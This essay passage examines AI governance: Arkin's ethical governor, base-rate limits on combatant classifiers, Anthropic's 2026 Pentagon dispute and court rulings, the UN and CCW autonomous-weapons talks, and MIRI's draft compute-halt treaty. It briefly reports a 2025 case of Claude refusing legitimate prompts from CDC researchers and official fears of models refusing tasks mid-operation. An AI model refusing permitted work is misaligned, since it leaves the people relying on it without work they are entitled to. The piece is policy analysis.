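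Donors reasonably answer that they were paying for this research when few governments were, and that it would have gone undone if they had waited for a democratic mandate. Coefficient Giving is also looking for more donors. The existing ones don't all favor steering, either. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits and "off-switches" for AI, while Schmidt Sciences also pays for work that makes AI more capable. Despite these differences, the donors are still a handful of wealthy people.

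OpenAI is partly owned by a foundation, and Anthropic's new policy includes outside reviews. Both arrangements might catch mistakes or abuses, but neither gives the public a say in whether the companies should build powerful AI, or in which uses they should refuse to sell it for, including military ones. This makes the objection more serious for the companies than for the donors. If a donor funds a useless theory of AI safety, other researchers can ignore the theory, and the main loss is money. A company that builds a dangerous system endangers people who never agreed to the risk, even if its founders sincerely believe that somebody worse would have built it.

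## Can military use of AI be kept within limits?

Engineers who expect armies to use AI can try to build limits into the weapons, and companies that sell AI to armies can write limits into their contracts. Ronald Arkin, who expects autonomous robots to fight wars eventually, produced the best-known design for weapons with built-in limits. Anthropic tried contractual limits, and the US government blacklisted it in 2026 after the company refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use its models.

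### How the ethical governor works

James Watt's steam engines had a governor, a device that closed a valve when the engine ran too fast. Arkin borrowed the name for software that checks a robot's attacks before they happen. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, this "ethical governor" is separate from the software that finds targets and plans attacks. It works in five steps:

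1. Before the mission, programmers translate the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement into constraints that a computer can check. Some are prohibitions, such as never firing at a hospital. Others are obligations, which tell the robot to attack a certain kind of target, such as enemy tanks in a given area.
2. During the mission, the robot's other software proposes an attack. The governor collects the evidence about the target, its location and what is nearby.
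3. The governor checks the constraints. At least one obligation must apply and no prohibition may apply, or the weapon stays locked.
4. The governor estimates the harm to civilians and their property. It compares weapons, aim points and firing positions, looking for an attack whose expected harm is acceptable given the target's military importance. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.
5. If an attack passes, the governor unlocks the weapon. A human operator can overrule the governor but has to accept responsibility explicitly, and the system keeps a record.

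Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters are a legitimate target, but striking a cemetery is prohibited, so the governor keeps the weapon locked. The software did not have to recognize real people through real sensors, which is the hardest part of the job.

A computer can do the third step well if it has the right facts. The fourth is harder because the law of war has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Somebody has to choose the numbers before the mission, without knowing exactly what the robot will find. One benefit is that a commander must state in advance how much civilian harm he would accept, and others can check his answer.

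Arkin thinks a robot with a governor could behave better than many soldiers. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of soldiers and Marines agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them. Angry soldiers were more likely to mistreat noncombatants. A robot does not get angry or want revenge for a dead friend, and it does not have to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin claims only that robots could break the laws of war less often than people, not that they would be perfect.

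Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who campaigns against autonomous weapons, replies that robots lack pity as well as anger. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire when the rules would let them shoot, for example because the enemy is a frightened child with a rifle. A governor could copy this mercy only if a programmer had foreseen the situation. Nobody has shown whether armies would gain more from removing anger than they would lose from removing pity, and a simulation cannot settle the question.

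### Telling combatants from civilians

Sharkey's main objection to autonomous weapons is that robots could not reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, as the law of war requires. He made it in a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, "The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare", a title aimed at people who think the weapons are inevitable. Cameras and image software have improved enormously since then, but where combatants are rare, most of the people that a highly accurate system identifies as combatants can still be civilians.

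Suppose a robot watches 10,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants. Its classifier, the program that sorts people into combatants and civilians, is right 99% of the time for both groups. It correctly flags 99 of the 100 combatants, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 civilians, or 99 people. Half of the people it flags are therefore civilians.

The result depends as much on the crowd as on the classifier. This table shows what share of the flagged people are civilians:

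| Combatants in the crowd | Classifier right 95% of the time | Right 99% of the time | Right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 50% | 9% |

A manufacturer that tests a classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians could truthfully report that 99% of the people it flags are combatants. If an army then used the classifier in a busy town where only 1% of people were combatants, about half of the people it flagged would be civilians, even if its error rates stayed the same.

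Arkin replies that robots should be compared with soldiers, who also make mistakes. A soldier who was right 95% of the time would flag 95 combatants and 495 civilians in the same crowd. Arkin would also confine the robots to narrow missions, such as clearing a building or finding a sniper, where civilians are fewer or easier to identify. Because a robot can risk waiting, its governor could require a second look. If the two looks were independent and each was right 99% of the time, the robot would flag about 98 combatants and one civilian.

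Repeated looks at the same person may not be independent. A farmer whose rake looks like a rifle from one angle may well look armed from the next, and if the classifier was not trained on rakes, even a hundred looks will not help. Different kinds of evidence help more than repeated looks, but they take longer to gather.

Part of Sharkey's objection would still hold even if cameras were perfect. Being a civilian is a legal status, which a camera can't detect directly. A shepherd may carry a rifle to protect his sheep, and a fighter may wear ordinary clothes. It is illegal to attack a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, though his uniform has not changed. People get these cases wrong too, but they can use what they know about why other people act as they do. Arkin's narrow missions avoid many of the hard cases, but they also give up much of what makes autonomous weapons attractive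 to an army fighting in a city.

### Responsibility and dignity

In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whether the programmer, the commander or the machine is to blame when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong targets. The commander did not choose the target and may have had no way to predict it. Punishing the machine, Sparrow argued, makes no sense because it cannot suffer. He concluded that it would be unethical to use a weapon if nobody could fairly be held responsible for its actions.

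Arkin's design includes a "responsibility advisor", software that shows people before a mission what they are answerable for and requires them to accept it. The governor's records would help investigators establish what happened. These measures deal fairly well with errors that people could expect. A commander who sends a robot with a known error rate into a crowded market is responsible for the deaths in much the same way as one who shells it. The measures deal less well with errors that nobody could have predicted, because accepting responsibility doesn't give the commander any more control, so Sparrow's objection is strongest against the least predictable weapons.

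Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, would object even to a robot that never made a mistake. In a 2012 article in the same Red Cross journal, he argued that people have a duty not to hand over the decision to kill to an automatic process. In his view, a killing can be justified only if a human has considered the reasons for it, just as a fair trial needs a judge as well as a correct verdict. Many who share this view appeal to dignity and say that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life.

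Arkin again compares robots with what people do now. Soldiers massacre villagers and pilots bomb people they never see, so war already gives its victims little dignity. If robots killed fewer civilians, he thinks, the lives saved would matter more than how the decisions to kill were made. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks each victim of war now receives careful thought. But it does not refute Asaro, who can say that careless killing by people is also wrong, and better software would not settle their moral disagreement.

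The critic of the 2015 open letter who wrote in The Conversation lists all these objections and calls them serious, but he thinks AI researchers are "perfectly placed to tackle" them. He wants researchers to study the Australian military's manual on the law of war, work out which of a soldier's duties a machine could perform, and give governments experimental results to base policy on. This plan makes sense for recognition, where experiments can measure progress. It doesn't help with the last objection he lists, that robots should not decide to kill people, because no experiment could show whether that is true.

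### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Neither the directive nor any American statute bans them. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may satisfy this rule without approving each shot, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch the weapon.

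Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. The officials must consider whether the weapon will work as intended when an enemy tries to disrupt it, and whether operators can stop it if it fails. Supervised defenses that protect ships and bases from missiles are exempt from the review. The deputy secretary can also waive it when the military urgently needs a weapon.

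Like Arkin's approach, the directive treats autonomous weapons as acceptable if somebody has checked that they are reliable enough. But the department wrote the directive and can rewrite it without asking Congress, which weakens it as a limit. The department's tone has already changed under its head, Pete Hegseth. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

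### What Google and OpenAI promised

Google made the first prominent pledge in June 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven. It promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed both promises, which it could do without anyone else's consent. Demis Hassabis and another executive explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

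Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve defenses against drones. In June 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

Each step was small and had a justification. A military can use a chatbot to fill in medical forms, and shooting down an attacking drone saves lives. But outsiders can't rely on a company's limits if it revises them whenever a reasonable opportunity comes along.

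### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had also moved well into military work. The fullest account of its dispute with the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies largely on undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the company allowed them to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

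Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions in its agreement with the Pentagon. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have known if officials had broken the agreement. The Pentagon evidently saw no danger in these terms at first, because it gave the company a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million.

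That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. The talks continued by email for three months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

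On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

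Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. Much of it may be legal, he wrote, but only because the law has not kept up. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

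He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and would endanger both troops and civilians. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that they needed oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

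This position is much closer to Arkin's than to Asaro's. Anthropic was refusing to supply a product before it was ready, and would presumably have reconsidered once it was satisfied with the tests and safeguards. People who oppose autonomous weapons on principle should not count the company as an ally. Anthropic was also asking little of the Pentagon, since Amodei did not object to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine.

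On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But in the contract language it published, the limit on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI's limit would therefore have loosened if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, unlike Anthropic's exception. OpenAI also planned to run its models only in the cloud, which it said would keep them out of autonomous weapons because those need software on board.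 That would give some protection, but a weapon could still take instructions from a model over a radio link. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge because his company competes with OpenAI, called its safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

### The case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). He objected to a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions.

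The democratic part of this argument is serious, because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but nobody elected Amodei. It would be absurd for a general to need a software company's permission during a battle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company had proposed something like this in December 2025, when its leaders told him he would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

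But an exception of that kind would have been an addition to the contract, and the Pentagon could have followed the fixed limits without phoning the seller. Agreeing in advance not to use a product for two purposes does not give the seller control of the military. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the limits would have restricted it little at the time. It could still reasonably worry that it might need one of those uses later, or that ten suppliers might each forbid different uses.

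Michael's other argument, made in the four-page memo that justified the designation, was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agreed that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability from the government's point of view. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a mission-critical supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

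The worry has some basis, because companies train their models to refuse certain requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A model that refused to answer during a battle could get people killed. But the California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, contrary to the claim that the company could switch Claude off. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If unpredictable refusals are the problem, the Pentagon has the same problem with OpenAI and Google, and signing an "all lawful uses" clause does not change how their models were trained.

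Limiting military AI to "lawful" uses also restricts it less than it seems to. The main American limit on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, so the department largely decides what its suppliers must allow. On surveillance, Parnell said the practice was illegal, while Amodei said much of it was legal. Both could be right if they defined it differently, which is a good reason to spell out the limits in a contract.

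### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The first law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

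Lin based much of her reasoning on the government's behavior. She thought that people who really feared sabotage would not have acted as officials did. Days before calling Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity.

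The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, pressed Anthropic's lawyer hard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Both ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September.

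This case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Katsas, who wrote the opinion, held that the law does not require a bad motive. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

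Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as requiring the same malicious intent as the other law, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). On that reading, the Pentagon would have lost both cases.

The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings are compatible on the two laws but harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that officials acted largely because Anthropic had criticized them, but the D.C. Circuit found no link between the criticism and the exclusion, which it attributed to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. The appeals judges gave weight to evidence that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin noted that one unnamed executive had asked a contractor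 about the operation, and that Amodei had then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not cover the rest of the government, and Lin's order still blocks Trump's wider ban. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the decision broadly.

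On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reports that the government asked the court on 18 November to deny the request, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. The request was still pending on 20 November.

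Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that a rehearing is possible, but estimating its likelihood would also require counting the requests that the court rejected.

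Even if Anthropic won its lawsuits completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's limits. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its supplier. The lawsuits are about whether the government may do more to a company than stop buying from it.

### What refusing cost, and what it changed

Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It made that claim in a lawsuit, so it has reason to make the loss look large. Anthropic still went public on 19 November, and was worth almost $2 trillion that day according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post that draws on CNBC's coverage. Founders of small companies that depend on military contracts can see what happened to Anthropic, and their companies might not survive the same treatment.

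Michael told CNBC the next day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who supplied the military if not weapons developers. The restrictions he described were much broader than the two that remained at the end of the talks, according to the court record. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although according to the same post it had used Anthropic's models during the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

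The Pentagon had little trouble finding other suppliers. Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI already had contracts with it, and Anthropic was the only one of the four that had not joined the new military network. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, competitors quickly offered their models for defense and classified work. As people who stress that suppliers are replaceable would predict, Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of some military work without keeping AI out of it.

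It is impossible to tell from public evidence whether the refusal prevented any particular use. The Pentagon denied wanting to build weapons without human involvement, and nobody has shown that Claude or a rival's model directs such weapons now. The dispute may have made OpenAI more careful to publish its own limits, since it signed under public scrutiny, but we can't know what it would have done if Anthropic had not refused.

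Hegseth's threat worked because he had other vendors. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, force one of the companies to comply, or make do with models that anyone can download. There was some support for a common position. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity, and another from several technology trade associations. But supporting a competitor's right to refuse is much easier than refusing alongside it, and antitrust law might make it risky for competitors to agree on terms together.

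Congress could pass limits that apply to every supplier, and Hegseth could not remove them by changing vendors or revising a directive. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded to the dispute by calling for binding rules on how national security agencies use AI. If a statute required human approval for certain attacks, "all lawful uses" would no longer include carrying out those attacks without approval.

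## Could development be stopped or slowed now?

An American law could bind every company that supplies the Pentagon, but it would not stop Russia or China from building autonomous weapons. In the autumn of 2026, governments had two opportunities to move toward international rules on these weapons, in New York and then in Geneva. No comparable negotiation exists for powerful AI, but researchers have drafted a treaty that would halt its development, and some of the companies that build it have briefly stopped parts of their work.

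### 163 votes to 5

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

This vote almost certainly took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, although some reports, such as one from Hürriyet Daily News (2026), describe it as a vote of the Assembly itself. These resolutions normally go to a vote in the committee and then in the full Assembly. In 2025 the committee approved one by 156 to 5 on 6 November (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), and the Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6 on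 1 December (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Neither vote obliges states to negotiate.

The votes show that governments can change sides. In December 2023 the United States voted for an earlier resolution, while India and Mali joined Russia and Belarus in voting against it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site that supports a treaty. Three years later the United States opposed the newer resolution, while India and Mali did not. Some of these changes may be due to differences in wording, since the 2023 resolution mainly confirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons.

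### How consensus weakened the text in Geneva

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. About 100 of the treaty's 128 members wanted legally binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). More than 70 states had already accepted the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations and wanted to finish a treaty within a year, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage.

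Under the consensus rule, one country can block a meeting's agenda as well as its result. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and that its procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings. Citing Politico, Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto. Part of this dispute had little to do with autonomous weapons. Excélsior reported before the conference that Russia wanted to prevent the EU from using it to denounce the war in Ukraine.

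Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed text changed during the week:

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
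| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a legal group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports confirm the result. States will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and the experts will report back in 2028. The instrument may or may not be binding.

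Russia rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States was willing to talk but not to commit to a binding result. It proposed five years of discussions on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans looked for a compromise while the Russians deliberately obstructed the talks.

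The two countries had weakened the expert group's report in September. Their delegations spent about 15 hours making changes and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine.

Russia's veto also makes it hard to tell how many other governments would have blocked a treaty, because none of them had to. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument", so the Guardian counted both among the opponents of a binding law. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

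Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "concrete result". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The outcome goes further than that of the previous review conference in 2021, which only sent the subject back to the experts, but any member can still veto the instrument in 2028.

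### The case against a binding treaty

Some governments argued in Geneva that the laws of war are already sufficient. Those laws apply whether a person or a program picks the target. The United States delegation also said in 2021 that a non-binding text would clarify what international law requires and promote responsible behavior, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The United States has also cited the precision of autonomous weapons.

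The ICRC's proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, even if they are accurate. Its legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Precision is a reasonable argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but the ICRC's proposal is narrower and would allow an accurate missile defense.

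Existing law makes commanders responsible for attacks, but states disagree about how much control a commander must have over an autonomous weapon, which weakens the argument that the law is sufficient. If it already required a person to check each target, the United States and Russia would have had little reason to remove that requirement from the September report. A treaty could add the requirement if existing law lacks it.

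### A treaty without the military powers

The CCW has not restricted a new type of weapon for about 30 years. States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside it, as they did in 1997 for landmines and in 2008 for cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who helped with the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

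Campaigners gave the same advice after the 2021 conference. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, said it was time for committed states to lead a process elsewhere, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. Five years later, the main negotiations are still in the CCW. Many governments seem to prefer weak talks that include the military powers to a strong treaty that leaves them out.

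A treaty might not stop development, because it would bind only the states that join it, and the United States has shown no sign of wanting to. In October the United States set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Stanciuc. Countries that feel threatened by Russia might also refuse to give up a weapon that Russia keeps, as five of them recently did with landmines. A treaty that allowed defenses against missiles and drones would require them to give up less.

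An outside treaty could still stop its members from making, buying or exporting antipersonnel autonomous weapons. It could also make it harder for companies to find parts and investors for the weapons. That would slow their spread without ending their development.

### From research grants to a prohibition

Max Tegmark complained after the Geneva conference that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". His Future of Life Institute distributed research grants funded by Elon Musk in 2015, but has since concluded that research alone is not enough.

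In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk signed it and launched xAI the same year. None of the leading companies announced a pause in response.

In 2025 the institute went further, with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The prohibition had no fixed end date, unlike the 2023 pause, which would have ended after a set time unless somebody extended it.

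Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. He would allow "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these, such as a system that is brilliant at designing medicines but can do little else. He would also cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for any harm.

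Aguirre shares the steering strategy's aim of gaining the benefits of AI, but he rejects the idea that a responsible company should build powerful AI first. He writes that each participant in the race believes it will be the best steward of the resulting power. Even if a company solved the technical problem of control, a few people would have enormous power over everyone else.

Aguirre calls superhuman AI "far from inevitable", mainly because a handful of companies make the specialized chips it needs. That is a good reason to think governments could stop it if they agreed to, but it doesn't show that they will agree. He says that what is missing is political will.

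### How inspectors could check a halt

Drexler doubted in 1986 that inspectors could enforce a ban on AI, because software is intangible. The most detailed answer so far is that inspectors could look for the hardware. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains how the treaty would work.

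The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum, and training a downloadable OpenAI model took about five times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

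To enforce the limits, governments would carry out four main tasks:

1. *Find existing chips.* Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers to locate them.
2. *Track new chips.* Inspectors would follow them from the few factories that make them.
3. *Put large groups of chips in monitored data centers.* Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, anywhere else. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
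4. *Check what the chips are doing.* Inspectors would have continuing physical access, at least at first, and would need to distinguish training a new model from running an old one.

A rough calculation shows why the draft allows small groups of chips to go unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A cheat who wanted to finish in a month would need about 770 chips, which are harder to hide.

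This protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and the same 16 chips could then train a model as capable as one at today's limit in about 18 days. More dangerous models would take longer, but each year a small group would come closer to being able to train them.

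For this reason the draft also prohibits some research, including work on more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea but is necessary here. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Monitoring researchers is much less reliable than counting chips, because a researcher can have an idea at home, and a state that wants to cheat can employ people foreign inspectors don't know about.

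### Who would enforce it?

Coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or refused to join. If those failed, they could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. The main description doesn't specify these steps, but they could presumably include sabotage or military force. That might deter a small country, but trying it against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous.

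Neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to comply, so the agreement would depend on both still preferring a joint halt to a race, as in the first version of the two-country example. Inspections could give each country warning that the other was cheating, but the warning might be short. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a government that abandoned the agreement could start training immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but they chose a milder plan that keeps existing AI available.

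They also estimate the effect of a partial halt. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, but they illustrate why countries could avoid powerful AI by acting together, even if it is nearly inevitable when only one of them acts.

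Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt the industry, risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors and give governments new powers that they could abuse. They answer the last objection by arguing that superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That comparison favors the treaty only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would see little benefit from the treaty's surveillance.

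They also respond to people who would rather build defenses, arguing that some attacks may always be cheaper than the defense against them, and that biological weapons may be an example. This is a good argument against relying on defense alone. They make a stronger claim, that we are overwhelmingly likely to encounter at least one catastrophic technology with no defense against it, but this is a guess about technologies nobody has invented yet.

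The draft has never been tested in a real inspection, and Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not worried enough to adopt it. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent, and then adding the restrictions. The draft is stronger evidence that a halt is technically possible than that one is likely.

### How the option could disappear

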